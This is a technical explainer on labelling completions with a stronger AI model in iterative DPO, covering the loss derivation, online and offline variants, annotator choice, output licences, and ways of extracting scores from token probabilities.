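# Labelling Completions with a Stronger Model in Iterative Preference Optimisation: Cost, Time and Quality

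## How the method works and where it came from

Preference optimisation is a late stage of language model training in which the model learns from comparisons between answers. An annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one, and training then makes the model more likely to write answers like it. The annotator used to be a person but is increasingly a second language model, usually a stronger one than the model in training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, a common method for the training step. In iterative preference optimisation, developers repeat the cycle several times, each time on new answers from the partly trained model.

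Human labelling is slow and expensive, and *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) points out that human labels may also be inconsistent when the group of annotators changes between batches. A model can apply the same instructions to every pair and have the next batch ready when training needs it. However, its choices only estimate what people would have chosen. If it favours long answers more than people do, for example, that bias recurs across thousands of pairs and ends up in the trained model.

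### One round, for one prompt

Practitioners call an answer a completion, and they call the model being trained the policy. The policy usually starts as an SFT model, one already trained on example answers through supervised fine-tuning.

Suppose the prompt is "How do I get candle wax out of a cotton tablecloth?" The policy generates four completions, with some randomness in word choice so that they differ. In the first, the advice is to freeze the cloth, scrape off the wax and iron the rest into kitchen paper. The second has the same advice at three times the length. In the third, the advice is to use hot water straight away, which drives the wax into the weave. The fourth starts well but becomes repetitive.

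The annotator reads all four completions and scores them, say 9, 7, 3 and 4 out of ten. A script pairs the highest-scoring completion, marked "chosen", with the lowest, marked "rejected", to make a preference pair, and discards the other two. The developer does the same for thousands of other prompts and trains the policy to favour the chosen completions over the rejected ones. The updated policy then answers a new batch of prompts to begin the next round. These answers need new labels because the policy may have stopped recommending hot water and started making some other mistake that the old pairs don't cover.

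The annotator never has to write the ideal answer. Rafailov and colleagues say preference data caught on partly because relative judgements are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

### From a preference to a loss

DPO rests on a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each completion *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden score, its reward *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the chance of one completion beating another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

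$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)), which turns any number into a probability. Two completions with equal rewards each win half the time. A completion with a one-point lead wins about 73% of the time, and one with a three-point lead about 95%. The model therefore allows for disagreement on close calls. But the reward includes anything that sways the annotator, not just quality, so if longer completions tend to win comparisons, length will raise the reward.

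Before DPO, developers used this model in two steps. They trained a reward model, which gives a completion a single score, on the labelled pairs. Then they used reinforcement learning to push the policy towards high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model, normally a copy of the SFT model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution to that penalised problem. The best possible policy is the reference model, reweighted by reward:

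$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The term *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every completion the model could write, far too many to compute. But the equation can be turned round to express the reward through the policy: *r* equals β log(π\*/π_ref) plus β log *Z*(*x*). Bradley and Terry's formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. *Z*(*x*) is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a preference probability written in terms of two language models, and its negative logarithm is the DPO loss for one pair:

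$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

Training lowers the average of this loss over all the preference pairs. The symbols are:

- *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the chosen completion (the winner) and *y_l* the rejected one (the loser).
- *h*(*y*) is the log-ratio of completion *y*: the logarithm of π_θ(*y* | *x*) divided by π_ref(*y* | *x*). It is positive when the policy is more likely than the reference model to write *y*.
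- π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the policy, with its trainable parameters θ, gives to completion *y*. π_ref is the same quantity for the frozen reference model.
- β sets how strongly the reference model holds the policy back. A smaller β lets the policy move further.

Direct preference optimisation uses no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. It still penalises drift from the reference model, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that this penalty is implicit in the use of that model.

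### What a wrong label does

Suppose β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the policy gives the good tablecloth answer about 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, a log-ratio of +2. The hot-water answer has fallen to about 0.37 times its reference probability, a log-ratio of −1. The margin inside σ is 0.1 × (2 − (−1)) = 0.3, and the loss is −log σ(0.3), about 0.55. At the start of training, when the policy and the reference are identical, the margin is zero and the loss is 0.69, so the policy has made some progress on this pair.

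If the label were flipped, so that the annotator preferred hot water, the margin would be −0.3 and the loss about 0.85. Training would reduce that loss by shifting probability towards the bad advice, with a stronger update than the correct label would have produced, because the gradient of the DPO loss weights each pair by how wrongly the policy currently orders it. The weight is 0.43 with the right label and 0.57 with the wrong one. Rafailov and colleagues consider this weighting important because without it the model could degenerate into poor text. But the formula cannot distinguish a policy error from a labelling error.

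Random mistakes partly cancel out. If the annotator randomly flipped one label in five across many pairs like this one, the net push towards the better answer would be 0.8 × 0.43 − 0.2 × 0.57, or about 0.23, a little over half its full strength. Consistent mistakes are worse because more data from the same annotator doesn't average them out. An annotator that gets one pair in five wrong because it favours the longer completion steadily pushes the model towards longer answers.

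The standard loss also gives the same weight to a pair that the annotator found obvious and one it could barely decide. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how the French company Mistral changed this for its small models, replacing the hard winner and loser with a two-sided loss that weights each completion by its probability of being preferred. In the tablecloth example, if the annotator were 80% sure of the correct order, the loss would be 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.85, or about 0.61, and training would push the model less strongly towards the preferred completion.

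The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. Log-ratios of −1 for the chosen completion and −4 for the rejected one therefore give the same loss as +2 and −1, even though the policy has become less likely to write the chosen completion in the first case. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* (2026) lists several later variants of DPO that add an anchor to make the chosen completion's own probability rise.

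### Offline, iterative and online

The loss does not specify when the labels arrive, and developers have settled on three arrangements.

In offline DPO, the developer collects and labels the pairs once, before training starts. Rafailov and colleagues described the method this way, with humans labelling completions sampled from the reference model. They also expected people to reuse public datasets, whose completions often come from another model. For that case, they suggested first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen completions to narrow the mismatch between the two models.

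Iterative DPO collects new labels each round. In Yang and colleagues' version, the latest policy generates several completions for each prompt in a new batch, the annotator labels a selection of pairs, and training continues from that policy. The reference model remains the SFT model throughout. Other pipelines restart from the SFT model each round and train on the old and new pairs together.

Online DPO shrinks the round to a single training step. The current policy writes two completions, the annotator ranks them, and the policy updates at once. No team of people could keep up with this, and a very large annotator may struggle too. Mistral's developers use a trained reward model as the annotator. *Voxtral* (2025), which covers Mistral's speech model, describes a text-only reward model that ranks replies from a transcript of the conversation. Both *Voxtral* and *Ministral 3* report that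 the online form was more effective than the offline one. *Ministral 3* attributes this partly to the way online training handles endless repetition, which small models sometimes fall into. When a completion loops during sampling, the system automatically marks it as the loser. A fixed dataset of other models' answers would contain few such loops.

Papers use the terms "iterative DPO" and "online DPO" inconsistently. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), by Winata, Zhao and colleagues, classifies iterative DPO as a form of online DPO because the policy generates its own training examples in both. The difference is large for someone paying for labels, because iterative DPO can wait a day for an annotator in each round, which is too long to wait at every training step.

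### From human labels to AI labels

Winata and colleagues trace reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017. By the early 2020s it was the standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Developers ran RLHF in repeated rounds well before AI annotators were common. Yang and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude, whose developers gathered human preference labels in weekly batches.

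In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI replaced human harmlessness labels with a language model's. The model compared completions against a short list of written principles, and Anthropic trained the reward model on its choices. People still wrote the principles and labelled completions for helpfulness. In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues described this line of work as needing only "weak supervision from humans in the form of a text rubric". Later studies compared such labels directly with human ones.

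Two projects in 2023 combined AI labels with DPO. For UltraFeedback, a public dataset, GPT-4 rated four completions for each of about 64,000 prompts. The completions came from a varied pool of models. Hugging Face trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, with DPO on pairs from that dataset, using no human preference labels. This was offline DPO on completions that Zephyr had not generated itself.

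Xu, Lee and colleagues proposed the loop in December 2023, under the name iterative DPO, in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They first trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 human-labelled comparisons. The trained model then wrote four completions to each of 20,000 new prompts, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst for each prompt formed a new training pair. Against a fixed OpenAI model, the win rate (how often a judge preferred the trained model's completions) was 50.2% after the first round and 53.6% after the second. The second round also used many more prompts, so fresher completions cannot explain the whole 3.4-point gain. The reward model had learned from human labels. In 2024, Guo and colleagues instead used a stronger general-purpose model to label completions, and did so at every training step.

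### Where developers use it now

Reports on openly documented models from 2025 and 2026 show DPO in regular use, sometimes with AI labels, mainly for general helpfulness and conversation. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes Arabic-centric models, reports that instruction following stopped improving with more supervised fine-tuning alone, and that the developers then used DPO for the preference stage. They also tried reinforcement learning but left it out of the released models. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a preference stage that used a mixture of human and AI labels. *EngGPT2* (2026) also describes a DPO-style stage. Each example contains two completions, which roughly doubles memory use, so the developers had to halve the maximum length from 32,000 tokens to 16,000.

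*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is the most informative case because it reports scores after each training stage. Its 32-billion-parameter chat model went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO on a mixture that included pairs judged by GPT-4.1, then reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, AI judge) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
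| MATH | 74.4 | 86.6 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 87.7 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO produced the whole gain in chat, and reinforcement learning then lowered the chat score by about ten points. Reinforcement learning produced most of the gain in competition mathematics. The chat score is somewhat suspect because an AI judge assigns it and AI judges also labelled part of the training data.

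The developers built some of Olmo's preference pairs without an annotator. They took the chosen completion from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, assuming that the larger model's answer was better. Combining these pairs with the GPT-judged ones worked better than using either kind alone. For Olmo's reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought, the developers used only the pairs made without an annotator. In single runs of the 7-billion-parameter version, average scores rose from 70.1 after fine-tuning to 72.7 with DPO, 71.9 with reinforcement learning and 74.1 with both. *Olmo 3* presents its use of preference tuning here as a departure from most recent work on reasoning models, which had skipped that step.

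Reinforcement learning is now the main method for tasks where a program can check the answer. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that every training prompt had an unambiguous automatic check, so training did not need a learned reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". Unit tests also don't reward an answer for being longer. *GLM-5* (2026) describes separate reinforcement learning for reasoning, general and agentic tasks. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) starts with checkable tasks, moves to software engineering, and finishes with RLHF for instruction following and interaction quality. By October its successor, in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), had merged the checkable and preference-based parts, sending each sample to whichever verifier or reward model suited it.

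Pipelines that no longer use DPO often still use an AI judge. For *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026), NVIDIA ran RLHF with a generative reward model, a language model that writes its verdict as text. In Olmo's reinforcement learning, a language model scores open-ended chat between 0 and 1. A biased or mistaken annotator is therefore a problem in these pipelines too.

The two kinds of training are also more similar than their names suggest. The usual reinforcement learning method in these reports, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several completions for a prompt, scores them, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. With only two completions, it makes the better one more likely and the worse one less likely. *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance* cites earlier work showing that this case is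 equivalent to online DPO.

Mistral trains its Ministral reasoning models with GRPO first and finishes with online DPO to improve the conversational quality that reasoning models tend to lack. Before each comparison, the developers remove the model's reasoning so that the reward model evaluates only what a user would see. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models improved substantially on chat benchmarks. The 3-billion-parameter model did not, but it did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations, and the company released that version.

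## Choosing the model that labels

A developer can get labels from a closed frontier model through an API, a large open-weight model, a trained reward model, a model no bigger than the policy, or the policy itself. These options differ in price, who controls the annotator, what the developer may do with the labels, and how well the annotator can judge the policy's answers. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much a stronger judge helps, and much of the conflict comes from differences in the tasks and in how the researchers measured success.

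### What each option needs

A closed model requires the least work from the developer, who needs an account, a prompt and a budget but doesn't have to collect labels beforehand or host a large model. The strongest models are also usually closed. The Allen Institute for AI used one, GPT-4.1, to judge pairs for Olmo 3. The drawback is that the developer has less control. Closed models may be unsuitable for medical or client data because prompts and completions go to another company. The provider can also withdraw the model halfway through a project, in which case a different judge, with different biases, would label the remaining rounds.

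A large open-weight model removes that risk, because the developer keeps the weights. It also gives the probability of every possible score, which is more informative than the score alone. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B this way to rate answers from a pool of 30 models. A model of that size needs a server with several GPUs and someone to keep it running.

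A reward model is much smaller and returns a number in a single pass, so it can label during training, as Mistral's does. But it first has to be trained on labelled pairs. It also goes out of date, because it learns from an early policy's completions and then has to score those of later policies. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) call such a reward model "stale" in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Retraining it on new pairs would help, but the annotator it was meant to replace would have to label them.

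A general-purpose model of the policy's own size needs no training labels and little extra hardware. The argument for using one is that comparing two finished answers is easier than writing a good one, so a model may give useful labels on answers it could not have written. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* for annotators weaker than the policy.

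The policy can also judge its own completions during training, as in the "self-rewarding" method that Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024 and Guo and colleagues discuss. This needs no second model, and the judge may improve along with the policy. However, the judge then has to have the policy's size and architecture, which is a waste if a better model is available. Its errors also overlap with the policy's. A policy that has learned to recommend hot water for candle wax will probably prefer the same advice when it judges, and self-labelling will then reinforce the mistake.

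Lee and colleagues used the same model checkpoint as both the starting policy and the judge on a helpful dialogue task. The judge rated each completion from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning. Human evaluators preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time. A model can therefore improve using its own judgements at least once, but the experiment did not test repeated rounds in which the judge changes too.

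### Permission to train on the labels

A label is a model output, even if it is only the letter A or B. In 2025, the terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restricted customers from using outputs to develop competing models. A company that trains a general assistant on labels from one of these providers clearly risks breaching the terms, while training an internal tool for summarising invoices may be allowed, though the wording is ambiguous. Providers revise these terms, so a developer should read the current version before labelling and ask for written permission if the product resembles the provider's own.

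Models with open weights can also have licences that restrict how developers use their outputs. Melikidze and colleagues list the licences of the 30 models in their pool. The Qwen3 models have the Apache 2.0 licence and Microsoft's Phi-4 has the MIT licence, neither of which limits the use of outputs. Cohere's Command A has a non-commercial licence, and Mistral Large has a research licence. Meta's original Llama 3 licence banned the use of outputs to improve other language models. From Llama 3.1 onwards, Meta allowed this use, provided that the name of any resulting model the developer distributes begins with "Llama".

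A developer who uses a reward model also has to check who or what labelled its training pairs. If GPT-4 did, OpenAI's terms may still matter. Licensing is simplest when the policy labels its own completions, since only the base model's licence is involved.

### How much annotator strength matters

The most direct measurements used PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023. Lee and colleagues had the large, small and extra-small versions choose between summaries of Reddit posts and compared their choices with those of human annotators. Label agreement, the share of pairs on which the model and the person chose the same summary, was 78.0% for the large model, 73.8% for the small and 62.7% for the extra-small. Choosing at random would give 50%. The smaller models were also more likely to choose based on the order of the two summaries, which probably explains part of their lower agreement.

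They then trained extra-small policies with reinforcement learning, using reward models trained on the labels. Human evaluators preferred the policy to the SFT model 71% of the time when the large model had labelled the pairs and 68% when the extra-small model had. The difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.07).

The policy trained with the extra-small annotator's labels kept most of the gain, which is surprising given how much worse those labels were. Agreements minus disagreements came to 56 percentage points for the large model (78 minus 22) and about 25 for the extra-small model, so the extra-small model supplied less than half the net signal per pair. A large dataset can make up for some of the loss, because random errors partly cancel out. Both sets of labels were also used to train an extra-small reward model, which may not have been able to learn everything the better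 labels contained.

A second experiment suggests that label quality does matter. Lee and colleagues trained two policies that differed only in how well their AI labels agreed with human ones, and the policy with the better labels had a significantly higher win rate. They caution that two policies are too few for a firm conclusion.

Annotator size made a larger difference in online DPO. Guo and colleagues used the same PaLM 2 sizes and the same summarising task, again with an extra-small policy, but the annotator's choices went straight into the DPO loss. Human raters scored the resulting summaries out of five:

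| Training method | Source of labels | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | PaLM 2 Large | 3.95 |
| Online DPO | PaLM 2 Extra Small | 3.41 |
| Offline DPO | People | 3.46 |
| Reinforcement learning | People, through a reward model | 3.38 |

The extra-small annotator roughly matched human labels despite its 62.7% agreement, although the human labels were disadvantaged by covering older completions from other models. The large annotator added another half a point. One reason for the contrast with Lee and colleagues' result may be the missing reward model. Another is that an annotator in online training has to judge the policy's newest answers. As the policy improves, the bad answers disappear, leaving the harder choices that a weak judge struggles with most.

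Guo and colleagues also tried an annotator that was smaller than the policy. Labels from PaLM 2 Extra Small improved a PaLM 2 Small policy on helpful dialogue, as judged by Google's Gemini Pro, but labels from the large model improved it more.

Size is only a rough guide when the models come from different families. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ten annotators on about 1,000 human-labelled pairs per task. The table shows how often each annotator gave the higher score to the completion people preferred.

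| Annotator | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 67.3% | 72.1% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2 72B | 75.0% | 73.3% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 61.2% | 70.2% | – |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.7% | 73.1% | – |
| Gemma 2 9B | 74.9% | 70.7% | 72.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8% | 72.4% | 74.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 68.1% | 70.1% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 75.9% | 72.4% | 72.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.3% | 74.3% | 81.6% |
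| GPT-4 | 76.1% | 73.8% | 79.1% |

With samples of this size, differences of two or three points could be chance, so there is no clear difference between a 7-billion-parameter Qwen and GPT-4 on helpfulness. On harmlessness, the same Qwen is 17 points behind. Gemma 2 9B did as well on summaries as a model three times its size. Figures are missing for Llama 3 because its safety training led to too many invalid judgements on harmful conversations for the researchers to report a result. A developer who needs safety labels should check how often a model gives invalid judgements before comparing anything else.

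All of these models are old now, and even a small current model may judge better than the larger models here. The policies have improved too, so the annotator's strength relative to the policy is still what matters.

### Why the best judge on a benchmark may be the wrong one

Developers often choose an annotator by its score on a benchmark for judges. Melikidze and colleagues used RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge can pick the completion known to be better. The three general language models scored similarly. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.706 and Qwen3-32B 0.731, while Qwen3-235B, with seven times as many parameters as the 32B model, scored 0.744. Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, scored 0.839 and led the public ranking at the time.

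They nevertheless chose Qwen3-235B, because policies trained on the reward model's scores had turned out significantly worse in early experiments. They give no figures for those experiments, so the size of the effect is unknown, and a different setup might have suited the reward model better. Their choice is still some evidence against the reward model, since it was cheaper and had the higher score.

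The benchmark and the training pipeline use a judge differently. Suppose a reward model badly overrates one completion in 50, perhaps because it scores a certain format too highly. A benchmark question with four completions has about an 8% chance of including at least one overrated completion. If a pipeline scores 30 completions and keeps the highest as the chosen one, that chance is about 45%, and the overrated completion is likely to get the highest score, so picking completions by extreme scores concentrates the judge's worst errors in the training data.

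A benchmark score also doesn't distinguish random errors from those caused by a bias that DPO would pass on to the policy. Skywork led Qwen3-235B by 0.656 to 0.369 on following precise instructions, but trailed it by 0.844 to 0.851 on factuality. The overall score therefore exaggerates the difference for a developer who mainly cares about factual answers.

RewardBench 2 scores and the performance of trained models can diverge substantially, as the main experiment by Melikidze and colleagues shows, although they describe the two as highly correlated. They built several sets of preference pairs from the same prompts and used each set to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The figures are gains over the starting model.

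| How they made the pairs | Policy, average of four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B's answer over Qwen3-0.6B's, no annotator | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| Best and worst of 30 answers, by Qwen3-235B's scores | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| Two random answers, ordered by Qwen3-235B | +0.046 | +0.278 |

The pairs that trained the best policy also trained the worst reward model. They were the only pairs made without an annotator, and they relied on the same assumption about model size that the Olmo developers used. Much of their advantage came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, and this advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced DPO with two related methods, IPO and SimPO. Still, a strong annotator that had read all 30 answers did not beat a simple rule based on model size.

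That shortcut is of limited use in an iterative pipeline, where one policy writes all the completions. There is no size difference to exploit, so an annotator has to tell the good completions from the bad ones. The safest way to choose the annotator is to have two candidates label the same few thousand prompts, train a policy on each set of labels and compare the policies. In Melikidze and colleagues' setup, repeating a DPO run with a new random seed changed the average score by only about 0.003, so even modest differences between annotators would be detectable.

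### When a weak annotator is good enough

Two studies of weak annotators seem to contradict each other. *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) reports that a 125-million-parameter model gives labels as useful as human ones, while *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) reports that DPO has almost no benefit when the labels are weak.

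Tao and Li split a public dataset of human-labelled conversations in two. They trained OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, on one part with DPO. They then used it to label the other part, ranking completions by the reward implicit in its log-ratios. Its labels matched the hidden human labels 60.6% of the time. They trained larger models on either set of labels and scored their outputs with a separate reward model. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy scored 4.84 with OPT-125M's labels and 4.63 with human labels. Mistral 7B scored 7.90 and 7.19, respectively.

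The claim that the tiny model did better than people is weakly supported. Over five random splits of the data, the smaller policy averaged 4.81 with the tiny model's labels and 4.67 with human labels, a difference within the variation between runs. GPT-4 also rated policies trained on the two sets of labels about equally good. Even equal results are remarkable, though, because the tiny model's labels differed from people's on almost 40% of pairs.

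Most of OPT's disagreements with the human annotators did little harm because the two completions were close in quality. Where OPT and the annotators agreed, the reward model's scores for the two completions differed by 2.27 points on average. Where they disagreed, the human choice scored only 0.36 points higher on average, and OPT's choice scored higher in 44.3% of cases. When Tao and Li instead flipped human labels at random, at the same overall rate, the policy's score fell to 3.91, because many of the flipped pairs had one clearly better completion.

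Ye and colleagues chose tasks where an answer can be plainly wrong: school maths problems, database queries and a mixture of ordinary and unsafe instructions. A small model generated the demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, and a classifier built on the same model then compared completions for several rounds of DPO. The policies were larger, at 7 or 70 billion parameters. Fine-tuning worked fairly well, and the policies became more accurate than the small model. DPO then improved them little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse.

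To find the cause, they repeated the maths experiment with comparisons that were always correct. DPO now improved the policy, even though the demonstrations were as flawed as before, so the problem was the weak annotator's labels. Those labels also made β hard to set, because a small β let the policy learn the annotator's mistakes, while a large β kept it too close to the SFT model to unlearn the errors it had picked up from the demonstrations.

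The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Tao and Li | Ye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Conversation and summaries | Maths, database queries, safe instruction following |
| What the annotator learned from | Human choices between similar completions | Reference answers paired with a small model's poor attempts |
| What it labelled | More pairs from the same dataset | New completions from a larger policy |
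| Point of comparison | The same training with human labels | The SFT model before DPO |
| Who judged the result | Reward models and GPT-4 | Automatic checks, and GPT-4o for instruction following |

Much of the contradiction comes from the different baselines. Tao and Li found weak labels as good as the noisy judgements of crowd workers. They measured improvement from the untrained base model, so their gains include supervised fine-tuning, and they do not report how much DPO added on top. Ye and colleagues measured what DPO added. Weak and human labels could therefore be equally good while neither adds much to supervised fine-tuning.

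The second and third rows may matter even more for an iterative pipeline. OPT-125M labelled pairs like the ones it had trained on. Ye and colleagues' classifier learned to spot a small model's poor attempts and then had to compare two answers from a better model, which is closer to what happens after a few rounds of training. The judges also differed. A reward model trained on similar preference data may favour the same answers as the annotator, whereas a maths answer is right or wrong whichever answer the annotator prefers.

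For tone, helpfulness and summaries, a small annotator is a reasonable choice, especially if the developer can train it on some human labels from the same kind of conversation. Tao and Li nearly matched the result with human labels even when people had labelled only a sixteenth of the data. In one comparison, OPT-125M also did better than GPT-4, which was given only a prompt. Where correctness matters and no program can check the answer, the annotator needs to be better at the task than the policy, which usually means using a stronger model.

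A developer without access to a stronger model can still use weak comparisons, but with a method other than DPO. Ye and colleagues had their fine-tuned models write alternatives to the original demonstrations and used a small, weak model to judge which version was better. They replaced up to 15% of the demonstrations in each round and retrained the policy from scratch. The resulting policy beat the SFT model in all four simulated settings, using the same kind of labels that had failed under DPO. The method also worked when hurried human workers replaced the small model. In that experiment, DPO in its best setting improved the policy at first and then levelled off.

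## Getting a usable label out of the annotator

The same annotator can give good or poor labels depending on how the developer asks for them. He and colleagues found that GPT-4's harmlessness judgements agreed with people's on 79.1% of pairs when it scored each completion separately, but on only 55.6%, barely better than chance, when it saw both completions and picked one. The developer also has to decide whether the annotator should reason before answering, how to turn its answer into a number, and what to do when the verdict changes with the order of the completions.

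### Formats and the calls they need

In a comparison, the annotator reads the prompt with two completions and answers "1" or "2". In separate scoring, it reads one completion at a time and gives each a number. It can also rank a whole list in one answer. Some developers ask for separate scores on several aspects, which in the UltraFeedback dataset are helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. For K completions to one prompt, the number of calls is:

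| Format | Calls | K = 4 | K = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank the whole list | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score each completion once | K | 4 | 30 |
| Score each completion on four aspects | 4K | 16 | 120 |
| Compare every pair | K(K − 1)/2 | 6 | 435 |
| Compare every pair in both orders | K(K − 1) | 12 | 870 |

A developer who only wants the best and worst completions can skip some comparisons. With four completions, the annotator compares A with B and C with D, then the two winners with each other and the two losers with each other, which takes four calls instead of six. This works only if the verdicts are consistent. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the winner depends on which completions were compared first. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found that annotators whose verdicts change with the order of presentation also produce more of these cycles (a correlation of 0.93).

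Ranking a list is cheap and can be accurate if the annotator is strong. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested GPT-4o on conversations where all the human annotators had agreed on the better answer. GPT-4o put the two answers in the right order 86.8% of the time when it ranked the list directly, and 83.7% when it first wrote out a preference for every pair. But direct ranking was also the format most affected by the order of the answers in the prompt.

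Current pipelines often score each completion separately because the number of calls then grows only linearly with K. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model family, describes DPO data that OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored from 1 to 10. The developers used one prompt for helpfulness and another for safety, and in both they told the annotator to judge the final answer and not to penalise differences in the length of the reasoning before it.

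Researchers disagree about whether scoring or comparing gives better labels. In He and colleagues' experiment, scoring agreed with people more often for all ten annotators and on every task with results, though the gap was sometimes a fraction of a point. Wang and colleagues found that the better method depended on the annotator. On RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs with known winners, GPT-4o reached 90.5% by comparing and 88.0% by scoring, while Llama 3.1 8B reached 74.2% by comparing and 79.3% by scoring.

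Part of the conflict probably comes from how the two groups handled the order of the completions. Both showed the annotator each pair in both orders, but He and colleagues averaged the accuracy of the two verdicts, so a pair whose verdict flipped counted as half right. Wang and colleagues combined the annotator's probabilities from both orders before choosing a winner, which gives some of those pairs the correct label. GPT-4's 55.6% on harmlessness is also suspiciously low, since it could clearly tell the completions apart when it scored them, so the comparison prompt may have been at fault.

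Pairwise comparisons are also more easily swayed than separate scores by features that attract a judge without making the answer better. When Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added such features to answers in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, about 35% of pairwise preferences flipped, compared with 9% of separate scores. Several rounds of DPO give a policy many chances to learn these features.

Scoring each aspect separately gives the annotator narrower questions, but someone still has to combine the scores. Suppose one completion gets 5 for helpfulness and instruction following and 3 for honesty and truthfulness, and another gets the reverse. Both average 4, so the choice between them depends entirely on the weights. *Helpful or Safe?* points out that the version of UltraFeedback widely used for DPO reduces the four scores to one verdict even when helpfulness conflicts with safety. A developer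 who keeps the separate scores can change the weights later without relabelling anything.

### Reading a score from token probabilities

Before a language model outputs a score, it computes a number called a logit for every possible next token, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. Ordinary generation keeps only the chosen token and discards the probabilities, losing information about how close the decision was.

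For comparisons, Lee and colleagues read the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescale them to add up to one. The result is a soft label such as 0.6 to 0.4, which could also feed a two-sided loss like Mistral's. For scores from 1 to 5, the equivalent is the expected score:

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{5} k\,p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{5} e^{\ell_j}}$$

Here ℓ_k is the logit of the digit *k*, and *p_k* is its probability normalised over the five digits. Suppose the annotator gives one completion a probability of 0.6 for "4" and 0.4 for "5". Its expected score is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 5 = 4.4. Another completion with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets 4.2. The annotator would print 4 for both, so they would tie if scored from the text alone.

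Melikidze and colleagues use this formula with Qwen3-235B. They tell the model to output only a single digit, compute an expected score for each of UltraFeedback's four aspects, and average the four. They explain that language models tend to output high numbers, so many good completions would otherwise all get a 5.

Ties were common in Wang and colleagues' tests too. On a scale of 1 to 9, GPT-4o's most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B's was the same in 35%. The expected score still picked the right winner in about 70% of those tied pairs. Across all their models and formats, the average of the distribution was more accurate than the most probable answer in 92 of 120 cases. It also gave a better measure of confidence, reducing GPT-4o's mean squared error against human votes from 0.145 to 0.097.

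The method needs access to token probabilities, which not every API provides. A scale that ends at 10 can also cause a bug, because some models, including Qwen's, write "10" as two tokens. A script that reads only the first token would record a 10 as a 1.

A small difference in expected score is weak evidence that one completion is better. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) looked at pairs of answers that GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored almost equally, with average gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten. When asked to choose between the answers, the same models still picked winners, but the winner often changed when the researchers repeated the question. The expected score is most useful for finding the best and worst of several completions. If those two are only 0.2 points apart, the pair may not be worth training on.

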